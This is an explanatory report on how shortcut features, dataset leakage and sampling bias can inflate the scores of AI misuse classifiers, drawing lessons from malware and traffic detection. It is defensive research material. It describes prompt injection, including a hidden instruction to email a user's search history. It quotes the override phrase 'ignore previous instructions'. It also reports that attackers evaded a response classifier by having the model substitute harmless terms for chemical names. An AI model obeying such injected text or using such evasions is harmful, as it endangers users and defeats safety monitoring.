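# Shortcut features and dataset leakage in AI misuse classifiers, compared with malware and traffic detection

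## What misuse classifiers do and how a test can flatter them

A misuse classifier automatically flags harmful or forbidden use of an AI system. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these classifiers alongside their models because some people can still get dangerous answers from a model trained to refuse. For example, when Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it relied partly on classifiers to stop attackers from using the model's skill at exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

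Security researchers have long built detectors for malware and hostile network traffic, and they have learned to distrust laboratory scores. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists ten pitfalls that can make such detectors look better than they are. A detector may learn quirks of the dataset instead of signs of an attack. Its test data may overlap with its training data, or contain a far larger share of attacks than real traffic does. If AI misuse classifiers share these faults, they catch less misuse and block more innocent users than their published scores indicate.

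### Kinds of classifier

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to mark prompts or responses as safe or harmful. Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard are families of guard models, and *AprielGuard* (2025) compares a newer guard with them. A guard placed before the main model reads only the prompt and can reject it before the main model runs. A guard placed after the main model reads the prompt and response together, and the extra text helps. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example in which one guard model passes a prompt as safe, then flags it correctly once it can also read the response. *SalamahBench* (2026) distinguishes guards that wait for the whole response from those that classify it token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) as the main model produces it.

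A harmful response can look innocent without its prompt. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier that read only prompts and another that read only responses. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could evade the response classifier by having the model replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless terms, such as "food flavorings". Their new version judges each part of the response in the context of the prompt.

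An activation probe works from numbers instead of text. As a language model processes a prompt, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, the activations, and updates that list at each of its layers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest design. Take the activations x₁ to xₙ of a prompt with n tokens at one layer, multiply each by a list of learned weights w, average the results, add a constant b and squeeze the total into the range from 0 to 1:

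score = σ((w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The monitored model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a more elaborate probe with about 350,000 parameters for a model with 501 billion. Running it on its own graphics processor, they measured a 0.6% loss of output speed. With averaging, one harmful sentence in a long document barely changes the mean, so Kramár and colleagues also tried designs that keep the highest-scoring token. A probe works only with the model whose activations it reads.

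An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to decide whether a text breaks a policy. It needs no training for this task; developers append the text to the instruction and read the model's answer. Kramár and colleagues consider such judges more robust than probes on unfamiliar input, but running a judge as capable as the monitored model on every request could double the cost. Results also depend heavily on how the instruction is worded. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tried four wordings on the same prompts; the share of attacks caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and the share of benign prompts flagged ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%.

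Account-level review covers behaviour that looks harmless when each message is read alone. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for patterns across an account, such as an automated influence campaign.

### What happens after a flag

A flag may lead to a further check instead of a refusal. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little computation screens everything and passes doubtful cases to one that uses more. Kramár and colleagues rely on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high and call an LLM judge only for scores in between, which can keep the judge's share below 10% of cases. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because each one uses some extra computation but doesn't deny the user an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related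 arrangement for higher-risk uses. When a probe fires, the system pauses the reply on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content, then resumes the reply or stops it for good.

Anthropic's classifiers on Fable 5 hand a flagged biology request to a less capable model. Anthropic can also add instructions that steer the reply. OpenAI lists deeper automated review, manual review in certain cases, restricted access, suspension and bans as account-level measures. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. These figures can't be used as an error rate for classifiers because the bans cover every breach of Anthropic's terms, including its rules on supported regions, and most banned users did not appeal.

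### Attacks and harmful requests

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse, for instance by presenting the request as role-play. A prompt injection is an instruction meant to override the model's intended task. The user may type it, or an outsider may plant it in an email or web page that an AI agent will read.

Detecting an attack is different from detecting a harmful request. A blunt question about getting a gun illegally is harmful, but it contains no trick. A product description with a hidden instruction to email the user's search history to someone is an attack, even though its topic is harmless. Many jailbreaks are both. Datasets often put all of these under one label. For example, Fomin's collection counts harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden system information as "malicious". The guard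 model in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) likewise uses the same safe-or-unsafe labels for plain unsafe prompts and disguised ones.

A classifier's detection rate depends on the mix of malicious prompts in the test set, because classifiers catch some kinds better than others. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard flagged 97.4% of harmful requests but 28.9% of jailbreaks. On a test set with nine harmful requests for every jailbreak, it would catch about 91% of the malicious prompts. If the proportions were reversed, the same classifier would catch about 36%.

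A harmful request can also receive a harmless reply, such as a refusal, and a single label for the whole conversation hides the difference. Alfano and colleagues therefore split conversations into chunks and labelled each one separately. Labels also depend on the policy behind them. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign, and notes that whether a penetration test is lawful or criminal depends on who does it and under what authorisation, which the text of a request may not reveal.

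### Scores, thresholds and measures

To build a classifier, developers gather labeled examples and adjust the classifier's weights until misuse tends to score high and benign use low. They keep some examples out of training as a test split and usually publish the result on that split. Guard models and probes produce a score, so someone must also choose a threshold above which a case is flagged. The benign examples used to choose the threshold form the calibration set. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues calibrated theirs to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

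Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more innocent people. Anthropic deliberately blocks some probably benign requests, which it calls a "safety margin", so that fewer harmful ones get through. It later narrowed this margin for biology by rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, this cut the number of requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

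The basic measures all come from counting. Suppose a classifier faces 100 cases, of which 10 are misuse:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Benign | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

- Recall, also known as the true-positive rate, is the share of misuse that the classifier flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.
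- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are misuse: 8 of 17, or 47%.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are misuse: 10 of 100, or 10%.

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is 89% here. A classifier that never flagged anything would reach 90%, so accuracy isn't very informative when misuse is rare. Precision falls as misuse becomes rarer, even if the classifier stays the same.

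AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random misuse case scores higher than a random benign one. The 10 misuse and 90 benign cases make 900 pairs; if the misuse case has the higher score in 846 of them, the AUC is 0.94. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means random ranking. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier can have an excellent AUC and a badly placed threshold.

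### Shortcuts, leakage and sampling bias

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the dataset but is not reliably linked to what the classifier should detect. Arp and colleagues call this problem "spurious correlations" and give the example of a network dataset in which most attacks come from one region. A detector trained on it may learn to recognize a range of internet addresses instead of attacks.

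Dataset leakage means training or testing a classifier with information that would be unavailable in real use. Arp and colleagues call it "data snooping". It happens when researchers consult the test data before the final evaluation, train a detector on later samples and test it on earlier ones, or remove outliers using statistics of the whole dataset. Choosing the threshold that works best on the test split is also a form of leakage.

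Sampling bias is a difference between the collected data and the cases the classifier will meet. It often produces shortcuts, as in the network example, but it can also distort test results without them. If the benign data contains no questions from chemistry students, the false-positive rate will look low even if the classifier has learned something sensible about chemical weapons. Leakage can occur even in representative data, if copies of the same jailbreak end up in both the training and test sets. Sampling bias calls for broader collection, leakage for stricter separation of training and test data, and shortcuts for an examination of which features drive the decision.

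A toy benchmark shows how the three can work together. A researcher collects 1,000 prompts from each of four sources. The two misuse sources are role-play jailbreaks that all begin "Imagine two characters" and one-line harmful requests that all lack a final full stop. The two benign sources are office emails with a subject line and trivia questions that end in a question mark. The researcher shuffles the 4,000 prompts, trains on 80% and tests on the rest. A classifier that has learned only to recognise the four formats gets all 800 test prompts right, with 100% recall, a false-positive rate of zero and an AUC of 1.

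Now suppose the classifier is tested on a fifth dataset of 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts, all written as emails with subject lines. It flags none of them, so recall drops to zero, and because every prompt gets the same score, the AUC is 0.5. If the fifth dataset had consisted of role-play instead, the classifier would have flagged all 1,000 prompts. The random split could not reveal this problem because it put prompts from the same four sources in both the training and test sets. A held-out-dataset test, also called leave-one-dataset-out (LODO), trains on every source but one and tests on the one left out.

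Real benchmarks can have a problem similar to the toy one's. Fomin's collection has 17 datasets, counting two that share a system prompt as one; six are entirely malicious and five entirely benign. A simple classifier identified a prompt's source from a model's internal features 96.6% of the time. On one model, Fomin's probe reached an AUC of 0.996 when training and test data came from the same sources, and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out of training. The AUC fell noticeably but stayed far above chance, so the probe had learned more than where its prompts came from.

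### What the comparison predicts

If misuse classifiers share the faults of malware and traffic detectors, four things should follow, and each could turn out to be false.

1. Scores should fall on datasets that contributed nothing to training. A fall is not proof of a shortcut, since the new dataset may simply be harder or follow another policy.
2. Simple models that count words and ignore their order should match complex ones on the same benchmark. If the frequency of "pretend" and "ignore" does as well as a large guard model, the benchmark does not require much understanding of intent. The task might also just be easy, so the comparison needs repeating on an unseen dataset.
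3. Harmless edits should flip decisions. Removing a subject line or changing the layout leaves the meaning of a prompt alone, and a classifier that changes its verdict must be using the part that changed. This is the most direct evidence of the four.
4. Thresholds should not carry over to real traffic. A threshold that flags 1% of the calibration set may flag 5% of what users actually send. It can happen even when the ranking stays perfect: if every score in the new traffic is somewhat higher, the AUC does not move, but more benign requests cross the line.

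## Reviews of published papers

Testing those four predictions takes experiments, but two teams have tried to find out how common the underlying errors are by counting them in published papers. Arp and colleagues reviewed about a decade of security research from before chatbots became popular, and the second team reviewed research on language models.

### Ten pitfalls in security research

Arp and colleagues looked for ten pitfalls:

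1. Sampling bias: unrepresentative data.
2. Label inaccuracy: some labels are wrong, or change over time. Malware researchers often rely on VirusTotal, a service that pools antivirus verdicts, and these can be inconsistent.
3. Data snooping: their term for dataset leakage.
4. Spurious correlations: their term for shortcuts.
5. Biased parameter selection: researchers tune settings or thresholds on the test data.
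6. Inappropriate baseline: researchers compare a new method with too few others, often leaving out simple ones.
7. Inappropriate performance measures: the chosen measure, such as accuracy, hides what matters in use.
8. Base-rate fallacy: researchers overlook the rarity of attacks when they interpret results. With one attack per 100 benign cases, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.
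9. Lab-only evaluation: researchers test only in the laboratory and do not discuss practical limits.
10. Inappropriate threat model: researchers ignore attackers who target the detector itself.

The team searched for these pitfalls in 30 papers from four leading security conferences. Ten deal with malware or network intrusion, and the rest range from website fingerprinting to ad blocking. Two reviewers read each paper independently, then discussed it with a third present. They gave authors the benefit of the doubt and did not count a pitfall if the paper corrected for it or narrowed its claims. Before discussion, the reviewers' agreement was 0.832 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

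Sampling bias affected at least part of the work in 27 papers (90%), and data snooping in 22 (73%). Threat models, lab-only evaluation and performance measures were each a problem in more than half. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances. Reviewers marked spurious correlations as fully present in 20% of papers, but the true share may be higher, because readers often can't tell what a detector relies on when researchers don't try to explain its decisions.

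These percentages don't measure how much the flaws affect a paper's results. A paper with a mild sampling bias can get the same mark as one whose main result depends on that bias, so Arp and colleagues also re-ran detectors in four areas. They chose the 30 papers for their prominent use of machine learning, not at random, and they acknowledge that this selection is not free from bias.

The reviewers also contacted 135 of the papers' authors, and 49 replied, representing 13 of the 30 papers. All 49 accepted that their own paper might suffer from at least one pitfall, and on average they named 2.77. Their agreement with the reviewers' findings averaged 63%. People who disliked the audit may have been less likely to reply, so agreement among everyone contacted could be lower.

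The authors' views of the field sometimes differed from the reviewers' count. The base-rate fallacy was fully present in 10% of papers, but 77% of responses described it as frequent in security research. Opinions also varied on which errors are easy to avoid, with 62% saying this of inappropriate performance measures and 44% neither agreeing nor disagreeing about data snooping. Arp and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers lack a shared understanding of the pitfalls.

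### Nine pitfalls for language models

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) is a similar audit of research that uses or studies language models. Three people worked on both this audit and the first, so the two are not fully independent. The team screened more than 1,000 candidate papers from eight security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, and kept all 72 that met its criteria. Fifteen researchers took part, with two assigned to each paper.

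Their list covers problems that language models introduce or make worse. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers with it fully present, of 72 | Reviewer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Nobody checks scraped training data for planted content | 3 | 0.52 |
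| Inaccurate labels | A language model labels the data and nobody validates the labels | 8 | 0.72 |
| Data leakage | The model has trained on test data or other information unavailable in use | 15 | 0.28 |
| Model collapse | Training on text from language models risks degrading the new model | 10 | 0.43 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on artefacts | 4 | 0.45 |
| Context truncation | The input is longer than the model can read | 14 | 0.39 |
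| Prompt sensitivity | Researchers use one fixed or vague instruction throughout | 13 | 0.77 |
| Surrogate fallacy | Researchers extend findings to models they did not test | 14 | 0.27 |
| Model ambiguity | Researchers do not identify the exact model version | 53 | 0.69 |

Every paper had at least one of the nine pitfalls. Authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that reviewers rated as present, partly present or likely present. The nine don't include sampling bias in general or the base-rate fallacy, so we can't tell from the second audit whether researchers have become better at avoiding those two.

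Evertz and colleagues ran experiments on several of the pitfalls. About half of the vulnerable functions in three public code datasets are longer than 512 tokens, yet eight of the 15 papers on finding vulnerabilities used at least one model limited to 512 tokens or fewer. A misuse classifier with the same limit would miss a harmful request at the end of a long prompt. In another experiment, attempts to extract a secret from the model CodeLlama succeeded about 70% of the time on one heavily compressed version, compared with 18% on the uncompressed model. In a third, a model retrained for ten generations on code generated by its predecessors became steadily less stable.

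### Leakage through pretraining

Researchers who train a malware detector from scratch choose every training example, so they can keep the test set separate. A guard model starts as a general language model pretrained on a vast amount of public text, and developers often disclose little about that data. If someone posted a jailbreak benchmark online before the model's training cut-off, the model may have seen it.

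A clean split of the fine-tuning data therefore no longer guarantees that the test data is new to the model. Testing on a public dataset held out of fine-tuning has the same problem, because that dataset may still have been in the pretraining data. Activation probes can be affected too, since they use the internal state of a model that may have been trained on the test prompts.

Evertz and colleagues found leakage present or likely in 47 of the 72 papers (65.2%). It was fully present in 15, partly present in five and likely in 27. Elsewhere they give the total as 57%, without explaining the difference. Reviewers typically marked leakage as "likely" because the test data was public before the cut-off of a model trained on web-scale data. Their guidelines also allowed "present" without proof when researchers widely assume that a source, such as Wikipedia, was in the training data. Reviewers'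 agreement on leakage was only 0.28, among the lowest for any pitfall. The 65.2% is best read as the share of papers in which readers have good reason to suspect leakage.

To measure the effect of leakage, the team used the three code datasets, in which each function is labeled vulnerable or safe. They trained a small language model, CodeT5+, on 60% of each dataset and kept 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They then trained five more models per dataset, adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the test data to the training data.

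They scored the models with F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The classifier in the earlier table of 100 cases has 47% precision and 80% recall, so its F1 is 0.59. Evertz and colleagues calculated F1 separately for vulnerable and safe code, then averaged the two scores.

Leaking 20% of the test data raised the score by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost linearly with the amount leaked. Simple memorisation would produce roughly this pattern. A model that only memorises a fifth of the answers closes about a fifth of the gap between its score without leakage and a perfect score. By that reasoning, the same leak would add only about 0.01 to the score of a classifier that reaches 0.95 without leakage. The experiment also made leakage easy to exploit, because the model saw each leaked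 item ten times with its label. In pretraining, a model might see an item once and without a label. The gain of 0.08 to 0.11 therefore can't be used to estimate how much pretraining inflates a guard model's score.

The same team then tested whether existing models had memorised one of the datasets, PrimeVul, which draws on well-known public software projects. They gave seven models the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 commit messages (programmers' notes on a change) and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of them, even when a 75% overlap in words counted as a match. The team also found no pages from the relevant projects in the web archives used to train GPT-3. They concluded that leakage was unlikely, although a reviewer going by dates would have suspected it.

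The suspicion proved correct for another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 programming tasks taken from public projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI searched more thoroughly than Evertz and colleagues. It used another model, which had been given the answers, to question each target model for up to 15 turns and adapt its approach. A model's failure to recite a test item after one fixed prompt is therefore weaker evidence of an uncontaminated benchmark than it may seem.

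Evertz and colleagues recommend testing on data from after the training cut-off, or comparing scores on data from before and after it. This comparison is hard to interpret for jailbreaks, because newer attacks may also differ in kind. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports that one guard model's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on newly written ones, but the new prompts also used different disguises.

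Writing a private test set helps less than one might expect. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five routes by which a test can be compromised, and keeping the test private closes only the first:

- The test items themselves are in the training data.
- The material from which someone wrote the items is in the training data.
- The training data contains the outcome that an item asks the model to predict.
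- The items are new, but they follow a pattern that is common in the training data.
- The model finds the answers during the test, for example by searching the web.

The fourth route seems especially relevant to misuse classifiers. A researcher can write a new role-play jailbreak and keep it secret, but if it follows a familiar template, the classifier may respond to the template rather than the request itself. Angulo and colleagues suggest changing surface details that should not matter and reporting how much the score changes.

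There is some evidence that tests of misuse classifiers overlap with their training data. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a widely used detector of prompt injections, achieved a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation, though an easy test could also produce a perfect score. GuardNet's own detector scored nearly perfectly on a test with some declared leakage, but reached an AUC of only 0.747 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 prompts that the paper describes as unseen by every classifier compared. Some classifiers may nevertheless have seen these prompts, since they come from a public benchmark that Young counts among those that guard models may have trained on.

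### How close the audits come to misuse classifiers

None of the 30 papers in the first audit is about misuse of AI systems. The nearest topics are social-network abuse (three papers) and online scams (one). In the second audit, 38 of the 72 papers study the security or safety of language models, but many of these are about attacks. Judging by their titles, the closest papers deal with toxic content, online hate, jailbreaks, and defences against prompt injection. No title mentions a guard model or an activation probe.

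The choice of conferences partly explains this. Two guard models that Young cites, R²-Guard and BingoGuard, appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference that the search didn't cover. The audits give good reason to check misuse classifiers for the same errors, but they don't provide an estimate of how many have them. The 38 papers on the security and safety of language models had just under two of the nine pitfalls fully present on average, slightly fewer than the papers on finding or repairing software vulnerabilities.

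The nearest thing to a test of a misuse classifier in either audit is an experiment on hate speech. Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published method in which a language model answers a series of questions about a tweet and then decides whether it is hateful, much as an LLM judge would. The original paper named the model only as GPT-4, so they tried three versions:

| Model version | Precision | Recall |
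|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 95.5% | 41.0% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 88.1% | 61.5% |

Recall halved from the first version to the second. The two later versions appear to have applied a narrower definition of hate. For example, GPT-4.1 classed an abusive tweet about an unvaccinated person as toxic but not hateful, because the tweet did not incite violence or hatred. Better instructions might have reduced the difference. Without them, someone who relied on the published recall but used another version of the model could miss far more hateful tweets than expected.

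## Re-run experiments on malware, code and traffic detectors

Several teams have rebuilt published detectors for malware, program code and network traffic, changed one thing about the data and retested them to measure how much the pitfalls inflate scores.

### Android apps from different stores

AndroZoo, a research archive of more than 11 million Android apps, draws on 18 sources, including the official Google Play store and several Chinese markets. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese markets. A dataset assembled without regard to origin will therefore get most of its benign apps from Google Play and most of its malware from Chinese markets, so a classifier can do well by recognising the store.

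Arp and colleagues measured how much this helps. They built two datasets from the same 10,000 benign Google Play apps. To one they added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets, and to the other 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. On each dataset they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. They took the features from two published detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS.

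| Detector | Measure | Malware from Chinese markets | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 |
| DREBIN | Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 |
| DREBIN | Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 |
| OPSEQS | Accuracy | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| OPSEQS | Precision | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| OPSEQS | Recall | 0.883 | 0.734 |

At these rates, DREBIN would miss 36 of every 1,000 malicious apps from the Chinese markets and 154 of every 1,000 from Google Play. Accuracy hardly changed because ten of every eleven apps are benign. One of the five strongest signs of a benign app was the address play.google.com, which has nothing to do with whether an app is harmful.

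The team retrained the classifier for the second dataset, so the comparison doesn't show how a detector trained on Chinese malware would perform on Google Play malware. That detector's recall could be lower than 0.846, since its training would have rewarded relying on the store's address. But Google Play malware may be harder to detect, perhaps because it had to get past Google's own checks, and that could explain part of the drop.

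DREBIN also found real signs of malware. When Arp and colleagues trained and tested it on one market at a time, its F1 was 0.807 to 0.879, compared with 0.885 on apps sampled from the whole archive. A misuse dataset that took its jailbreaks from a forum and its benign prompts from customer-service logs would have the same weakness as the mixed app dataset, and researchers could measure it the same way.

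### Simple baselines for code and traffic

VulDeePecker is a neural network that looks for security flaws in code. Arp and colleagues tested it on buffer errors, such as when a program writes more data to a block of memory (a buffer) than it can hold. The dataset has 39,757 code snippets, of which 26% are vulnerable. Some buffer sizes occur almost only in safe code. For example, 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 are in safe snippets, although overflowing a buffer of that size is no safer than overflowing any other.

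Before training, VulDeePecker cuts each snippet to 50 tokens and replaces names and numbers with placeholders such as INT1. These steps can remove the facts the label depends on. One shortened snippet, for example, no longer shows the length of the copied text or the size of the buffer. A classifier that labels such a snippet correctly must be guessing or using something other than those facts.

To see what the network used, Arp and colleagues applied an explanation method that scores each token by its influence on the verdict. INT1 was among the ten most influential tokens in 70.8% of snippets, and an opening bracket was among them in 61.1%. They conclude that the network relies on combinations of artefacts. The evidence that it uses buffer sizes is indirect, because placeholders replace the exact numbers in its input.

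A simple baseline, an SVM that used only runs of three tokens and ignored the snippet's overall order, caught 96.3% of vulnerable snippets at a false-positive rate of 2.9%. VulDeePecker caught 81.8% at the same rate, with 18 times as many parameters. The dataset evidently doesn't require a model that follows a program from beginning to end. The two AUCs were almost identical, at 0.986 and 0.984, so a researcher who compared only those would have missed the gap in recall.

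The same team ran a similar test on Kitsune, a detector of network attacks. Kitsune calculates 115 features for each packet (a small unit of network data) and passes them to 12 autoencoders, which are neural networks trained to reproduce their input. Another autoencoder combines their outputs. Kitsune treats traffic as suspicious when the networks reproduce it badly.

The test data was a two-hour recording of a small network of computers and household devices that becomes infected with Mirai, a type of malware that takes over such devices. As a baseline, Arp and colleagues counted the packets in a sliding ten-second window and flagged traffic outside these limits:

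lower limit = Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

upper limit = Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

A quarter of the clean windows have counts below Q1, and three quarters have counts below Q3. If Q1 is 100 packets and Q3 is 140, the rule flags any window with fewer than 40 or more than 200.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The task is easy on this recording because the packet rate changes sharply when the attack begins after 74 minutes, and all benign activity seems to stop. Results on this recording therefore can't justify using 13 neural networks instead of a packet count. Arp and colleagues don't claim that packet counts would catch Mirai on a real network, where the attack would probably be a tiny share of the traffic, or that Kitsune fails on other attacks.

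Prompt length would be a natural equivalent for misuse classifiers. If the jailbreaks in a benchmark are hundreds of words long and the benign questions only ten, a rule based on length alone will score well.

### Reliance on an artefact when real signal exists

Some security researchers train classifiers to identify who wrote a piece of code. They often use data from Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone solves the same problems, so a classifier can't identify authors by their choice of problem. Arp and colleagues used 1,632 files from the 2017 contest, eight from each of 204 programmers. Most contestants had pasted a personal template into their files, and these templates often contained code that the solution never used.

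The team tested two published methods. When they removed the unused code from the test files only, accuracy dropped by 48%. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained, accuracy was 6% and 7% below the original level for the two methods.

The 48% drop reflects how heavily the trained classifiers relied on the templates, although some of it may have occurred because the stripped files were unlike anything in the training data. The smaller drop after retraining shows that the remaining code contained enough information to make up most of the loss. The original classifiers could perform well with little of that information while the templates were available.

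A classifier's reliance on an artefact therefore doesn't prove that its dataset lacks real signal. Suppose a misuse classifier fails when someone removes the phrase "ignore previous instructions" from its test prompts. That would be a good reason not to deploy it, but the same dataset might still be good enough to train a better one. If retraining restores performance, that doesn't prove the dataset contains real signal either, since the new classifier may have found another artefact. Researchers have seen this happen with network traffic.

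### Testing on later malware

A random split mixes old and new examples, so a detector may be trained on malware from 2016 and tested on malware from 2014. Malware also comes in families of closely related variants, and training on one variant can be enough for a detector to recognise the others. In real use, new families that were not in the training data keep appearing.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. It set malware at about 10% of the apps, since estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%. It tested DREBIN and MaMaDroid, a detector that models how an app's functions call one another. The table gives F1 scores for a random split (ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set) and for a split by date.

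| Split | Malware in training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

With 90% malware, the split by date seems to make little difference because even a detector that flagged every app would have a high F1. Its precision would be 0.9 and its recall 1, which gives an F1 of 0.95, slightly above DREBIN's 0.94. With 10% malware, flagging every app gives an F1 of only 0.18, so F1 can show how much worse the detectors do on later apps.

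Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- Benign and malicious apps must come from the same period.
- The share of malware in the test data must be close to the share in real use.

The condition on matching periods prevents a shortcut. If all the malware is older than the benign apps, a classifier can separate them by checking for recently introduced Android functions. A dataset that paired jailbreaks from 2023 with benign chats from 2026 would have a similar flaw, because the events and products that people mention can reveal when they wrote.

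The team also proposed a measure called Area Under Time, or AUT, which summarises performance over a long test period. For a measure f, such as F1, taken in N successive months:

AUT(f, N) = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (fₙ₋₁ + fₙ)/2] / (N − 1), where fₙ is the value in month N

If F1 is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months, the AUT is (0.8 + 0.6)/2, or 0.7. Over 24 months, the AUT was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep-learning detector. MaMaDroid would have ranked first by the best scores in the original papers. DREBIN did better than the deep-learning detector for the first few months, so the best choice depends partly on how soon someone can retrain the detector.

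Scores fall partly because splitting by date removes many near-copies of test items from the training data. But malware also changes over time, so even a detector that relies on sensible features can become outdated. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the work, reports that classifiers may remain inconsistent over time even when researchers retrain them.

### Errors inside a traffic dataset

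Network researchers have used flawed benchmarks for decades. KDD-Cup99, one of the earliest public datasets for detecting network attacks, appeared in 1999 and drew a critical review the following year, according to *Network Intrusion Detection*. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity created CICIDS2017 to avoid the problems of older datasets. It contains more than 2.8 million flows of simulated traffic. A flow is a series of packets exchanged between the same two addresses and ports, using the same protocol, within a set time. Some flows are benign, and others come from attacks such as password guessing and denial of service (DoS), which overloads a server.

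In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen checked how the institute had built this dataset. They found that the institute's software ended a flow as soon as one side signalled that it had finished sending. Under TCP, which most of these connections use, the connection stays open until both sides have done so. The software recorded the leftover packets as a new flow with the original flow's label. These leftovers made up 25.9% of the dataset. A classifier could tell one attack's leftovers from another's by features such as header length, which came from the attack tools and were unrelated to the harm the tools were meant to do.

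The labels also had problems, because the institute labelled flows by their addresses and recording time without checking that each one contained an attack. When Engelen and colleagues corrected the flows and set aside those in which the attacker sent no data, the number labelled as brute-force attacks on a website fell from 1,507 to 151. Botnet flows, in which infected machines contact the attacker, fell from 1,956 to 738. In many of the discarded botnet flows, the receiving machine had refused the connection.

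The classifier had learned to associate botnets with reset packets, which can signal a refused connection. Its F1 for botnet traffic was 0.60 on the original data and 0.99 on the corrected data, so dataset errors can lower a score as well as raise it. The new score needs some caution because the absence of reset packets was an important sign of botnet traffic in the corrected data, and the researchers may have helped create that pattern by removing failed connections.

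These problems were easy to miss because overall accuracy was 0.99 both before and after the corrections. Hulk, a DoS tool, was supposed to keep connections open but sent requests to close them, which made the attack ineffective. The classifier still identified its traffic with an F1 of 0.99. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) later reviewed errors in both this dataset and its 2018 successor.

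### Shortcuts that replace one another

*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduced Trustee, a tool that imitates a trained classifier with a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. A network expert can read the tree and judge whether the questions make sense.

One classifier they examined had almost perfect published results for recognising traffic from virtual private networks (VPNs), which send a user's data through an encrypted connection. It read the first 784 bytes of each sample, but Trustee reproduced all its test decisions with a decision tree that used three bytes. The ordinary traffic always began with an Ethernet header, a block of data about the local network. About 90% of the VPN samples had no such header, so the same byte position held different information. For example, byte 49 was a protocol number in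 VPN samples and part of a device's hardware address in most others.

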